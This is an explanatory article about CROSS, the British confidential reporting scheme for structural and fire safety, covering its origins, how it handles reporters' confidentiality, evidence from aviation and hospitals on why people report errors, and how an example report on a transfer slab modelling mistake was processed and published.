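# Confidential reporting schemes for structural safety, such as CROSS

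## What CROSS is and why it was set up

CROSS, short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, is a British scheme through which engineers and others who design, build and look after structures report safety problems in confidence. A few staff know who sent each report, and they remove every detail that could identify the reporter, the firm or the project. Volunteer experts add comments, and CROSS publishes the result for free so that others can avoid the same mistake. The scheme started in 2005 as Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety, took its present name in 2021 and now also covers fire safety. Its parent bodies are the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) and the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), and it has branches in the United States and Australasia. According to Livesey (2025), in *What we're learning from CROSS*, the scheme has published more than 1,000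 reports.

ICE's *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a 2017 report about an eight-storey building. Several columns were missing from drawings generated from a digital model, and nobody noticed the mistake before it passed into construction. A firm that discovers such a mistake can correct it and carry on, but an engineer in another office using the same kind of model is unlikely to hear of it unless someone reports it.

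### Errors that leave no public record

A latent error is a mistake in design or construction that is already present in a structure but has not yet caused visible harm. The missing columns became a latent error as soon as builders began to work from the drawings. A near miss is an event or discovery that could have caused serious harm but did not, and it need not involve a mistake. In a CROSS report from 2015, a crack in a decorative ceiling from the 1920s led an inspector to discover that the hessian hangers holding up the plaster had decayed over decades. The reporter suspected that the ceiling would have fallen if it had been flat rather than arched.

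Discoveries like these rarely enter the public record, because court cases usually require a loss and ministers order inquiries into disasters. Technical journals could publish accounts of errors caught in time, but the engineer would have to sign them, and a client who recognised the project might object. The record therefore consists mostly of collapses, which are a poor sample of mistakes because they include only those that every check missed. To learn which checks work, people also need to know about mistakes that a check caught.

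### Learning from collapses

On 16 May 1968, part of Ronan Point, a London tower block made of large concrete panels, collapsed. Many British designers of such buildings had relied on a code of practice, CP114, without asking whether it covered this type of construction. According to engineers.scot's *Structural design failures*, the code dealt mainly with beams and columns cast on site and neglected how to connect panels. The committee of inquiry worked quickly, first meeting on 30 May and largely finishing its report by the beginning of August.

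Two steel box girder bridges then collapsed during construction in 1970. This type of bridge had developed rapidly during the 1960s. The collapse of the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales killed four people. A few months later, on 15 October, the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35 (Firth, *Learning from history*). Within three weeks of the Melbourne accident, the environment secretary, Peter Walker, told Parliament that he would appoint an independent committee to examine how engineers designed and erected such bridges (Hansard, 1970).

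The presidents of ICE and IStructE set up the Standing Committee on Structural Safety (SCOSS) in March 1976. International Fire and Safety Journal's *CROSS UK marks 20 years of confidential safety reporting* connects its founding with both Ronan Point and the box-girder failures. The presidents asked the committee to study trends in design, construction and maintenance, and to tell them where research or a warning seemed desirable. According to SCOSS's *Seventh Report of the Committee*, which covers the two years to July 1987, it took up nearly 60 topics in about ten years, including the misuse of computer programs in design.

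The same document gives an example of how the committee worked. Ynysygwas Bridge in West Glamorgan, a short concrete span built in 1951 with tensioned steel cables running through its beams, collapsed without warning under its own weight in December 1985. The county council traced the failure to corrosion of the cables. SCOSS then discussed the cause and the risk to any similar bridges with the council, the Department of Transport and the government's road research laboratory. All this evidence became available because the bridge had fallen. The committee could not say why earlier inspections had not revealed the corrosion.

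Nobody was hurt at Ynysygwas, but the committee knew that the profession's good record owed much to luck. It pointed out that a school in Camden, a swimming bath in Edmonton and a polytechnic cafeteria in Plymouth had all been empty when they collapsed. It also sought detailed records for a study of accidents on building sites, but could not obtain them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, kept its records confidential and prepared detailed ones only for incidents it had investigated. The large contractors' records were inadequate and too few to analyse.

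Alastair Soane, the first director of CROSS, wrote in *CROSS Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety* (2020) that SCOSS had learned of accidents through public sources such as technical journals and court cases, and that its members recognised that many events never reached them. This is slightly too simple, because the seventh report closes by inviting engineers and the public to bring their concerns in confidence to the secretary or any member, and the committee described this there as the reason for its existence. But the formal terms of reference did not mention such a service, and the invitation gave only an address to write to. It did not promise that other engineers would be able to read what a correspondent had sent in.

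### From a reader survey to a pilot

SCOSS kept asking for information. In *Improving Structural Safety Through Feedback*, Menzies (1993) argued that practising engineers would help make structures safer by telling the committee about potential failures. In a 1998 survey, readers of the trade magazine New Civil Engineer overwhelmingly supported a scheme like CHIRP, which takes confidential safety reports from people in British aviation. According to Mark Hansford, ICE's director of engineering knowledge, the magazine campaigned for such a scheme in association with ICE.

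Three years later SCOSS invited views on whether a confidential system was needed and whether people would use it, according to *SCOSS issues "benchmark" report* (2001). The second part was the harder question, since a reader who favours a scheme in a survey may still never send it anything. The committee had also come to see why information was scarce: the prospect of a dispute or of enforcement action often stopped people from releasing what they had learned. (It used "latent errors" in a narrower sense, for flaws that enter through poor procurement, codes and regulations, and called the mistakes of designers and site staff "active errors". Either sort can sit in a building for years.)

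SCOSS suggested a pilot in one of its two-yearly reports and announced the pilot alongside the next, according to New Steel Construction's *Confidential reporting scheme will help air structural safety concerns*. The campaigners already had a British example in CHIRP, but *Sharing structural and fire safety intelligence* (Gibbins, 2021) reports that Soane modelled CROSS on an American scheme with which he had a working relationship, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. CROSS adopted the ASRS way of handling reports, in which staff remove identifying details before experts draw the lessons. It could not offer the limited legal protection that American pilots get for reporting, because engineering institutions have no power to grant it.

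A launch notice, *Scheme aims to improve structural safety* (2005), presented CROSS as a way to reduce the risk of another Ronan Point, or of another collapse like the one at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. CROSS began as a six-month trial, and Soane recalled in IStructE's *A milestone for CROSS* that he and his colleagues had no idea whether it would succeed. The first newsletter came out in November 2005 with brief comments on a number of short reports. Its first heading was "Near misses", ahead of "Collapses".

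For the next decade and a half SCOSS and CROSS worked side by side, and from 2012 they shared the name Structural-Safety, according to Designing Buildings' *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures UK*. SCOSS continued to gather public information and issue alerts, while CROSS collected the confidential reports, kept the database and published the newsletters. Soane (2021) wrote in *CROSS Update* that CROSS had received 1,000 reports by December 2020. The two merged in 2021, according to the record of a 2025 meeting, Hazards Forum's *Engineered Systems Special Interest Group* (2025). The merger explains why ICE's *Help CROSS to create a safer built environment* gives 1976 as the year the two institutions founded CROSS-UK, the British branch, when that is the year they founded SCOSS.

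The extension to fire safety followed a recommendation in the government's review of building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. International Fire and Safety Journal dates the extension to 2019, while IStructE's *CROSS* says the government funded it in 2020. The earlier date looks doubtful, because Soane's slides from January 2020 still list the scope of fire reporting, and who should report, as matters for consideration. Gibbins notes that engineers had already been reporting fire problems for years where fire and structure overlapped. The 2021 relaunch added a separate panel of fire experts, a new website and a new name. The new name dropped the word "confidential", but reporting remained confidential.

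### Confidential and anonymous reporting

CROSS receives reports in confidence and publishes them anonymously, according to Livesey, the scheme's head of operations. People who write about CROSS often call it anonymous; ICE's anniversary article, for example, describes professionals raising concerns "anonymously". Livesey's description is more exact, and the difference determines much of what the scheme can do.

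An open report includes the author's name, as does a signed article or an on-the-record complaint to a regulator. In confidential reporting only a few named staff know who the author is, and in anonymous reporting nobody does.

The British rail hotline CIRAS has taken confidential reports since 1996 but refuses anonymous ones, explaining that its analysts need to be able to contact the reporter. They talk to each reporter to build up a full picture of the problem, and can come back with more questions. They pass the concern to the company responsible, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter, and return with the company's response. The reporter can then question that response, still unidentified, and comment on how the process went.

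CIRAS also uses the conversation to protect the reporter. Even with the name removed, a date, a place or a turn of phrase could reveal the source to colleagues, and the reporter is the person best able to judge whether it would. The analysts therefore ask about the concern in detail to make sure that nothing in it identifies the reporter or a workmate. After they close a report, they destroy the identifying details.

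Some of these reasons do not apply to CROSS, because it does not take questions to a firm and bring back answers. Designing Buildings' *About Structural-Safety* explains that CROSS rejects anonymous reports because its staff could not verify their contents. This is a strong reason for a scheme that publishes reports, since a muddled or malicious account would reach thousands of engineers with the backing of two professional institutions. Reporters also review the final text before publication, and staff cannot send a draft to someone they cannot identify.

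A confidential scheme, unlike an anonymous one, requires reporters to trust the staff, who for a time hold information that could do harm if it leaked. CROSS limits this risk. In the pilot, only the director was to know the names, and twenty years later, according to the Hazards Forum record, still only "a select few" did. Staff discard the identifying information once they have prepared the report on a case, according to Bell (2019) in *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety*, an article introducing the American branch.

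### What CROSS leaves to others

IStructE tells prospective reporters that CROSS is not a regulator, does not apportion blame and cannot intervene in a particular project. CROSS also does not investigate incidents. The authorities deal with significant ones, and CROSS relies on the reporter's account and its experts' assessment of it. A published report therefore often gives one person's view. In a case from 2010, for example, demolition workers took down several arches beneath a building without fully considering how the rest would behave, and left one standing. The reporter described the result as "very dangerous".

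CROSS is also not a whistleblowing service. John Carpenter, then the secretary of SCOSS, said this at the launch of the pilot, and according to Hazards Forum the scheme still refers whistleblowers to regulators. A whistleblower wants somebody to act against a particular firm or make a particular building safe. The authorities cannot do either without knowing which firm or building is involved, and CROSS removes that information.

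IStructE advises engineers with an urgent concern to raise it first with the organisation concerned and, where there is one, a line manager, rather than with CROSS. If that fails, they should go to the regulator, which may be HSE or, for a building, the local authority, and consider whether to give up confidentiality. Engineering New Zealand likewise says that a report to CROSS-AUS, the Australasian branch, does not replace an engineer's ethical obligation to resolve a problem or take it to a regulator. In 2025 Britain's Building Safety Regulator appointed CROSS-UK as its official voluntary reporting system until at least 2028, but this did not change who is responsible for what, and ICE describes the scheme as entirely independent.

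Someone who knows of an unsafe building could report it to CROSS, feel they had done their duty, and leave the occupants at risk. The scheme works best when people fix a problem before reporting it. Soane wrote that many of the most useful reports come from inside organisations that have met a problem, found a solution and then submitted the lesson for others. For a building with columns missing from its drawings, that would mean correcting the structure first and then telling the rest of the profession.

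## Why engineers hide errors and what makes them report

An engineer who finds columns missing from a set of drawings has to correct the drawings but doesn't have to tell CROSS. CROSS therefore depends on each engineer's private decision to report, even though reporting takes time, carries some risk, and mostly benefits strangers in other offices.

An engineer who reports an error can face serious consequences. Colleagues may blame them, and an employer may discipline or dismiss them. A client who recognises the project may sue for negligence or take the next job elsewhere. Professional indemnity policies, which pay negligence claims, commonly forbid an engineer to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so a frank account of a mistake could put the cover at risk. The Institution of Structural Engineers cites worries about co-workers, client loyalty and insurance as reasons why CROSS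 is confidential. Writing the report also takes time that no client pays for.

An engineer may still report an error because they feel a professional duty to, want to protect other people from harm, or hope the report will prompt changes to a code or checking procedure.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A person reports when

*B* > *p* × *C* + *e*

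where *B* is the benefit of reporting as that person values it, *p* is the chance that the report exposes them, *C* is what exposure would cost them, and *e* is the effort of reporting.

Suppose the owner of a small practice thinks that being identified as the source of a report would cost £200,000 in legal fees and lost work, and puts the chance at one in 50. The expected cost is £4,000, and few people would pay that much to help strangers. If CROSS convinces the owner that the chance is one in 2,000, the expected cost falls to £100. That is less than the value of the afternoon spent writing the report, so further secrecy would make little difference to the owner's decision.

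Nobody does this sum on paper. People decide using their own estimates of *p* and *C*, so a scheme that has never leaked a name will still lose reports from those who do not trust it. The rule also applies only to people who have recognised a problem and know where to report it. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of the Danish aviation regulator, includes both conditions in a diagram of the reporting decision. Beside value and fear, the diagram lists whether people know the system and find it easy to use.

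CROSS has struggled to become well known in the industry. Livesey explained in *Safety reports stress need for cultural change* (2023) that people must know of the scheme and trust it before they will send reports. Newsletter subscriptions had grown by 40% since the 2021 relaunch, while the number of reports had risen only somewhat. Livesey expected subscriptions to grow before reports did, but conceded that subscribers were still few compared with the number of people in the industry.

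A scheme can encourage engineers to report in three ways. Keeping their identity secret makes exposure less likely. Immunity from punishment protects those who are identified anyway. Visible feedback gives them more reason to report, because they can see that somebody used what they sent. People often treat the three as one thing, called "no-blame", partly because the best-known aviation schemes offer all of them. ICE's *CROSS-UK* compares CROSS with the "no-blame reporting" of airlines. CROSS blames nobody, but it cannot stop a client, an employer or a court from blaming someone.

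### What ASRS protects

The American scheme on which Soane modelled CROSS grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control. Connell reports in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that another airline's crew had misunderstood the instruction in the same way six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but the other airlines did not hear of it.

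The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within months it arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, expecting this to protect reporters' identities and so bring in more information. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a form with an account of the event and a strip of identifying details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They pass reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the national accident investigators and the FAA, with the pilot's name still attached. With any other report, staff can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it to the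 pilot as proof of having reported, keeping no copy, and delete everything in the account that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved. The FAA states that nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality under NASA's management.

A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the pilot. But the FAA may learn about the altitude error in some other way, for instance from a controller, and in that case it can still pursue the matter. The pilot then needs a waiver. The FAA may formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if four conditions hold:

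- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

This waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. A pilot who has made a mistake already faces some chance, *q*, that the FAA will notice and impose a penalty, *S*. Reporting removes that penalty, so the pilot should report when *B* + *q* × *S* is greater than *p* × *C* + *e*. The FAA describes the immunity as "an incentive to report incidents". The time limit strengthens this incentive, because without it a pilot could wait to see whether the FAA had noticed the mistake and report only then.

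The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing the pilot. Pilots also cannot be certain in advance that they will qualify for it. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm article, discusses a case in which the conduct was not deliberate but still did not count as inadvertent.

CROSS offers engineers confidentiality but not immunity. If a client independently discovers an engineer's mistake, the engineer's legal position is the same whether or not they reported it to CROSS, so the term *q* × *S* drops out of the calculation. But CROSS does not need a deadline. It accepts reports about past work as long as they are still relevant, so an engineer can wait until they have changed employer or the period for a claim has ended.

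| Design feature | Effect on the decision | ASRS | CROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifying details | Lowers the chance of exposure | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on using the report for enforcement | Lowers the cost of exposure | Yes, except for crimes and accidents | No |
| Waiver of penalties | Adds a personal benefit | Yes, on conditions | No |
| Publishing lessons | Raises the benefit | Yes | Yes, with experts' comments |
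| Help with reporting | Lowers the effort | Separate forms for different occupations | Staff edit rough text |

### The Danish law and its effect

In 1997, Denmark's aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of incident reports under freedom of information rules. Airlines criticised the regulator, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it supplementary information. According to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen by 1998 to half its 1996 level. Christensen mentions no change in the penalties for mistakes during those years, so the loss of secrecy is the most likely explanation, although two annual totals are weak evidence.

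Danish air traffic controllers often kept quiet about letting two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow (a "loss of separation") because they feared sanctions, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up. Parliament voted unanimously to change the law, with effect from August 2001.

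Controllers, pilots, mechanics and airports must now report incidents or risk a fine. A person who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. The employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty to keep the service safe, but not to punish them.

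GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, described the result at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. In the year before the change, Naviair received 15 reports, all of losses of separation. In the first year after it, Naviair received 980. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50, and the rest covered many kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported at all.

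Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at an international conference. The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and, according to a 2007 talk by Christensen, was still averaging about 3,700 a year.

Denmark made all the changes at once and added a fine for not reporting, so it is hard to tell which part of the reform was effective. Naviair also set up a department of six investigators and specialists, who replied to each reporter on receiving the report and again after analysing the event. It briefed controllers in groups twice a year, replaying radar recordings where possible. The fine alone probably explains little, because a duty to report is hard to enforce when only the controller noticed the event, but no Danish figure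 separates its effect from that of the other changes.

In the Netherlands, by contrast, prosecutors took three controllers to court over a 1998 incident. The trial court fined two and acquitted one, and an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, which describes the experience of the Dutch air traffic control company LVNL, lists 45 reported incidents caused by controllers in 2000, 36 in 2001, 26 in 2002, 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. LVNL blames the prosecutions for the fall and adds that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents in this period. Fear of punishment could explain the fall, but reporting recovered before Dutch law began to protect reporters in 2006. Controllers may have begun to feel safer before the law changed because LVNL had spent years lobbying politicians and prosecutors. The counts are also small enough for chance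 to have played a part.

### Whether feedback matters more than fear

American air traffic controllers could already report to ASRS, which offered confidentiality and protection from FAA discipline, but few did. ASRS received at most 1,689 reports from them in any year from 2001 to 2011. In the late 2000s the FAA, their employer, set up a separate programme under an agreement with their union. That programme received 8,474 reports in 2010, according to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012).

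Confidentiality is unlikely to explain the fivefold increase, because controllers already had it. In the new programme, local committees investigated and resolved each report, whereas ASRS deliberately stays out of corrective action and follow-up. The two programmes also differed in their rules on punishment and their union backing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. A few controllers still wrote directly to ASRS (56 reports in 2011), and its director, Linda Connell, did not know whether they were unaware of the new programme or preferred to keep some matters out of it.

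Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) tested the role of fear more directly. Researchers followed an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees, 400 of them front-line operators, for two years. For about the first six months, operators involved in an incident reported it to their line manager, who typically reminded them to be careful or sent them for retraining. After that, they could report it to a safety team of fellow operators, and nobody outside the team could connect them with the incident.

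Reports increased after the change, as the researchers had expected. But operators had been quite willing to confess under the old system. A quick admission of "human error" satisfied the manager, closed the case and prevented awkward questions. One operator admitted to not telling the manager the whole truth, with the manager's encouragement. Fear had produced short, misleading reports from which the organisation learned very little. The main reason people gave the researchers for becoming more willing to report was that they now felt they could "make a difference".

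This finding comes from one organisation, and the researchers helped guide the change they were evaluating. Interviewees may also find it easier to talk about making a difference than about having been afraid. Still, the finding agrees with the American controllers' behaviour, and it matters for CROSS because CROSS can give feedback but cannot grant immunity. The Institution of Structural Engineers tells prospective reporters that trends in past reports have led to new industry guidance. Publication can also prompt people who had not thought of reporting. For example, someone reported a school collapse only after an alert had gone out.

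### Managers and drug errors in eight hospital units

A boss's attitude can determine whether anyone hears of a mistake. The best-known evidence comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of eight units in two American teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected the units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors.

For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units each day and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Edmondson surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

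The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and it was higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a correlation of 0.74). Edmondson concluded that well-led units probably did not make more errors but were more willing to reveal them. The observer's ranking of the units by openness also closely matched their error rates, except for one unit.

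She supported this reading by sorting the errors according to how they had come to light. Errors that investigators knew about only because someone volunteered them correlated strongly with coaching, at 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, which staff were less able to conceal, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Drug harm that involved no error did not correlate with leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units had more vulnerable patients.

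Edmondson's study covered only eight units, which is very few for a correlation, and the survey's own measure of willingness to report was more weakly correlated with error rates (0.55, not significant). Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. Later research supports part of the argument. Munn, Lynn and Knafl (2023), in *A study of error reporting by nurses*, surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers and found that inclusive leadership and a sense of safety in the team mattered for speaking up. McKnight's *Study finds medical error reduction trigger* describes a Belgian study of 54 nursing teams, which found lower error rates where managers responded constructively to people who admitted mistakes. Openness may therefore reduce real errors while bringing more of the remaining ones to light, so a raw count can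 rise or fall.

Edmondson told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that these differences exist between small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than between whole organisations. A nurse in a punitive unit recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after an error. Managers in the open units often discussed their own mistakes with staff.

An engineer whose manager punishes mistakes can report an error to CROSS without telling the manager. But this helps only if the engineer knows about the error, and people who never discuss mistakes with their colleagues will find fewer of them.

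### What is known about engineers

Most of this evidence comes from aviation and hospitals, since there seems to be no published survey of structural engineers' reasons for staying silent. In 2001 SCOSS attributed the silence to fear of disputes and enforcement action, but this was the judgement of a well-placed committee rather than a survey finding. A panel that ICE set up after the Grenfell Tower fire reached a similar conclusion. According to The Construction Index's *Engineers call for new ways of raising alerts over structural safety*, the panel wanted ICE to do more to help engineers report concerns and near misses, and to tell members about their whistleblowing options.

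One person who used the rail hotline CIRAS said they would have been less comfortable reporting without it "due to repercussions". One account does not show how common such fears are, and testimony from satisfied users leaves out people who never reported.

Formal protection may also be less effective if the people it covers don't understand it well. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 captains at European airlines, where the law already protects people who report. The captains generally approved of the principle, but the researchers concluded that it had not yet encouraged reporting as much as it could and that airlines should explain it better. Engineers who only vaguely understand how CROSS handles names may likewise overestimate the risk of reporting.

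### Reporting one's own errors and other people's

Engineers who report their own mistakes risk a negligence claim and the loss of their reputation for competence. If they report somebody else's mistake, they may be thought disloyal, and perhaps lose work if the other firm guesses who wrote the report. Reporting one's own mistake is usually worse for the engineer, but it yields better information. An engineer checking another firm's drawings can see that columns are missing, while the person who produced the drawings may know that a software setting hid the columns.

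Aviation rules encourage people to report their own mistakes. The ASRS waiver protects pilots against penalties for their own violations, so pilots who have broken a rule have the most to gain from it. Danish law goes further by ensuring that a pilot's report about a controller's mistake does not incriminate the controller, as long as the controller reports the same event. This gives each of them a reason not to leave the reporting to the other. The Dutch rules give colleagues less protection. Prosecutors cannot use a report as evidence against its writer, but they can use it against others in a criminal case.

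Connell found that reporters to ASRS were willing to explain their own part in an event. CROSS has no comparable incentive, so its reports probably lean towards other people's mistakes and problems the reporter has already fixed. It does not appear to publish a breakdown that would confirm this. Soane wrote in 2015 that firms and individuals report their experiences in design, on site and in buildings already in use, but those experiences could involve their own mistakes or other people's. He later remarked that many of the most useful reports come from organisations that found and solved a problem, which suggests that some firms do report their own mistakes, at least once the danger has passed. When the firm itself decides to report, its staff need not fear dismissal for reporting, but the worry about clients and insurers remains.

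### The objection that protection shields carelessness

If people can escape punishment by reporting their errors, they may take less care, and some who deserve punishment may avoid it. The usual answer is "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but leaves them liable for recklessness or deliberate harm. Its supporters argue that punishing an honest mistake deters very little, because the person did not choose to make it, and teaches others to hide theirs. They also argue that serious misconduct is rare. Investigators at Naviair considered gross negligence and substance abuse extremely uncommon in aviation incidents.

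This answer works only if people know which conduct will be punished, and organisations have set different rules. New Zealand's aviation authority decided to act only against recklessness. But the country's aviation law also made carelessness an offence, and according to GAIN Working Group E, the authority believed this was why many people still hesitated to report. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline staff who took part in error investigations, but it excluded anyone with a "series" of errors, defined as more than one, and left managers to judge each case. An employee who had already made one error might therefore reasonably have kept quiet about a second.

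To deal with uncertainty about what counts as gross negligence, Dutch prosecutors, an aviation incidents bureau and the industry meet four times a year to discuss real cases and decide whether they would qualify. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, now analyses about 2,000 incident reports a year.

The objection is weak against CROSS as it stands, because a careless engineer gains no protection by reporting to it. It would matter more if Britain offered engineers immunity. When the FAA waives a fine, the government gives up the money. But the main threat to an engineer is a claim from a client who has paid for a defective building, and immunity from that claim would leave the client to pay for the repair.

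## How a report is processed, from submission to publication

An engineer submits a report through a form on the CROSS website, and several people work on it before other engineers can read it. Report 886, from 2020, illustrates this process. It concerns a large house where a concrete slab contained about half the steel it needed.

### The mistake in Report 886

The upper walls of the house did not line up with the walls below, so the designers needed a transfer slab at first-floor level, which is a thick concrete floor that carries load from walls or columns above to supports that are not directly beneath them. At least one wall on the slab was blockwork. According to Livesey, the designers entered the masonry in their computer model as slim concrete walls to save time.

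The designers were using finite element software, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how they share the load. Blockwork is strong when compressed but cracks easily when bent, so a blockwork wall has to rest on the slab along its whole length, whereas a reinforced concrete wall can span a gap like a beam. When the designers exported the slab to a second, two-dimensional program to work out its reinforcement, the wall became a line with the same stiffness. According to Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, this line acted as a beam as deep as the wall was high.

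The stiffness of a rectangular beam rises with the cube of its depth. For illustration, a wall 2.5 metres high would be ten times as deep as a slab 250 millimetres thick, and so a thousand times as stiff for the same width and material. Load goes to the stiffest parts of a structure, so in the model the wall largely held itself up, and the calculated deflection and steel for the slab both came out far too low.

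The builders cast the slab as designed. The blockwork above it then cracked so badly that somebody investigated and found the modelling error. By then the slab was about to receive a 75-millimetre screed, which would have added roughly 160 kilograms per square metre, about what British designers usually allow for people and furniture in a house. Workers propped the slab and later removed ceilings and diverted services to install a heavy steel beam under the wall.

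### A hand check that would have caught it

Imagine a strip of slab that spans 6 metres, with a wall crossing the middle and pressing down on it with 60 kN, the weight of about six tonnes. The bending moment measures how strongly the load bends the strip. If the ends of the strip are free to rotate, the moment is greatest in the middle, where it is

*M* = *PL*/4 = 60 × 6 / 4 = 90 kNm

The steel the strip needs is roughly proportional to this figure. An engineer whose model showed 45 kNm would provide about half the steel needed, and should find out why the model left out the other 45 kNm.

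A moment of 45 kNm in the middle of the strip could be correct if the supports hold the ends rigidly, but another 45 kNm would then appear at each end. However the ends are held, the moment in the middle plus the average of the two end moments must equal 90 kNm. In a model with the error from Report 886, the total would be lower because the imaginary beam would carry part of the load. This illustrative check ignores the slab's own weight and the way a real slab spreads load sideways, so it isn't suitable for design, but it is accurate enough to reveal an error of a factor of two.

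### Reading the report and removing the names

A reporter does not have to write much. Bell describes the American branch's entry form as simple and says reporters can attach photographs and figures. For a case like the slab, these might include pictures of the cracks and images of the model. The staff would have to check them as carefully as the text, since a drawing usually shows the names of the project and the designer.

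The report goes to the few staff allowed to know the reporter's name. Neil Gibbins, a fire safety consultant for CROSS-UK, calls them "Designated Persons" in an interview with Seymour (2022), *Checkpoint for risk*. They first decide whether the report belongs with CROSS. If it does not, CROSS helps direct the reporter to the right organisation, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *How voluntary occurrence reporting helps us learn and improve*. The scheme also accepts accounts of things that went well, such as a successful repair.

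Designated persons can then ask the reporter questions to establish that the reporter was in a position to know and to fill gaps in the account.

In the American branch, a director first deletes the reporter's name, then anything that identifies the project or the parties involved. In Britain, product names are also confidential, so the published version of Report 886 names no place, firm or software brand. It also does not reveal who made the mistake, stating only that the reporter's organisation "came across" the problem. That organisation may have designed the slab or been called in after the wall cracked, so an insurer could not treat the wording as an admission of fault.

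### The panel, the lawyers and the reporter's approval

The expert panel receives only the de-identified account. Its members judge whether it is credible and then what others could learn from it. They do not know who wrote it, so they must send any questions for the reporter through the staff.

The person who reported the slab had already proposed a remedy, which was to model a masonry wall standing on a slab as a row of separate columns with hinged ends. These columns only carry load downwards, so they cannot act together as a beam. The panel added that a quick look at the stresses in the modelled wall would have shown values that made no sense for masonry. It also warned that designers who model a floor of precast planks as one solid slab can make a related error, underestimating the load on the supporting beams. The panel questioned whether such a simple task needed such an elaborate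 model, and found it "disturbing" that nobody in the office or on site had noticed how little steel there was.

According to Gibbins, the text goes to legal review after the panel has commented, and the reporter checks it last. The legal review is meant to avoid trouble with prosecutions, as the Hazards Forum record explains. A published account could interfere with a case that the authorities are preparing against a builder over the same incident. A firm that readers could recognise might also sue over what the account implied.

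Soane's 2020 flow chart of the American process includes an extra round of review. After the panel has commented, a director drafts the public report, and the draft goes back to the panel and also to the lawyers and the reporter.

| Stage | Who handles the report | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, questions and removal of details | Designated persons | Everything, including the reporter's name and the building |
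| Technical comments | Expert panel | The de-identified account |
| Legal review | Legal reviewers | The de-identified account and the panel's comments |
| Final check | The reporter | The text proposed for publication |
| Publication | Anyone | The finished safety report |

IStructE describes the last check as approval, so a reporter who is unhappy with the text can refuse to approve it. The reporter may also spot a technical mistake introduced during editing.

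### What readers receive

Livesey describes a standard format with four parts. A safety report opens with an overview of a sentence or two, so that busy readers can tell whether it concerns them. The key learning outcomes follow, grouped by profession, such as engineers, clients or contractors. The edited account comes next, and the panel's commentary is last.

The grouping is useful because people in different jobs have different chances to catch the same error. A contractor has no reason to learn how software converts a wall into a line, but can be told to call the designer about unusually sparse steel under a heavy wall. Report 886, as printed in the magazine Building Engineer, consisted of little more than the account and the comments, and the magazine announced that a new layout was coming.

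The finished report goes into a free online database. Staff assign each report to categories, which lets them count how many concern design, construction or buildings in use. Subscribers to the website can ask to be notified when a new report appears, and CROSS has sent out selected reports in a quarterly newsletter.

A report can remain useful for years. CROSS (2024) republished the slab case in The Structural Engineer, IStructE's magazine, about four years after it first appeared. The panel also referred to the case when commenting on a later modelling error in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, which listed three more reports on similar problems. An engineer who looks up one mistake can therefore find out that others have made it. Transfer slabs came up again in Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301*.

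### Structures that identify themselves

Deleting a structure's name from a report does little to conceal its identity if it is the only one of its kind. The description in Report 886 might fit thousands of British houses, but many engineers could have identified a stadium roof or an opening bridge from one sentence.

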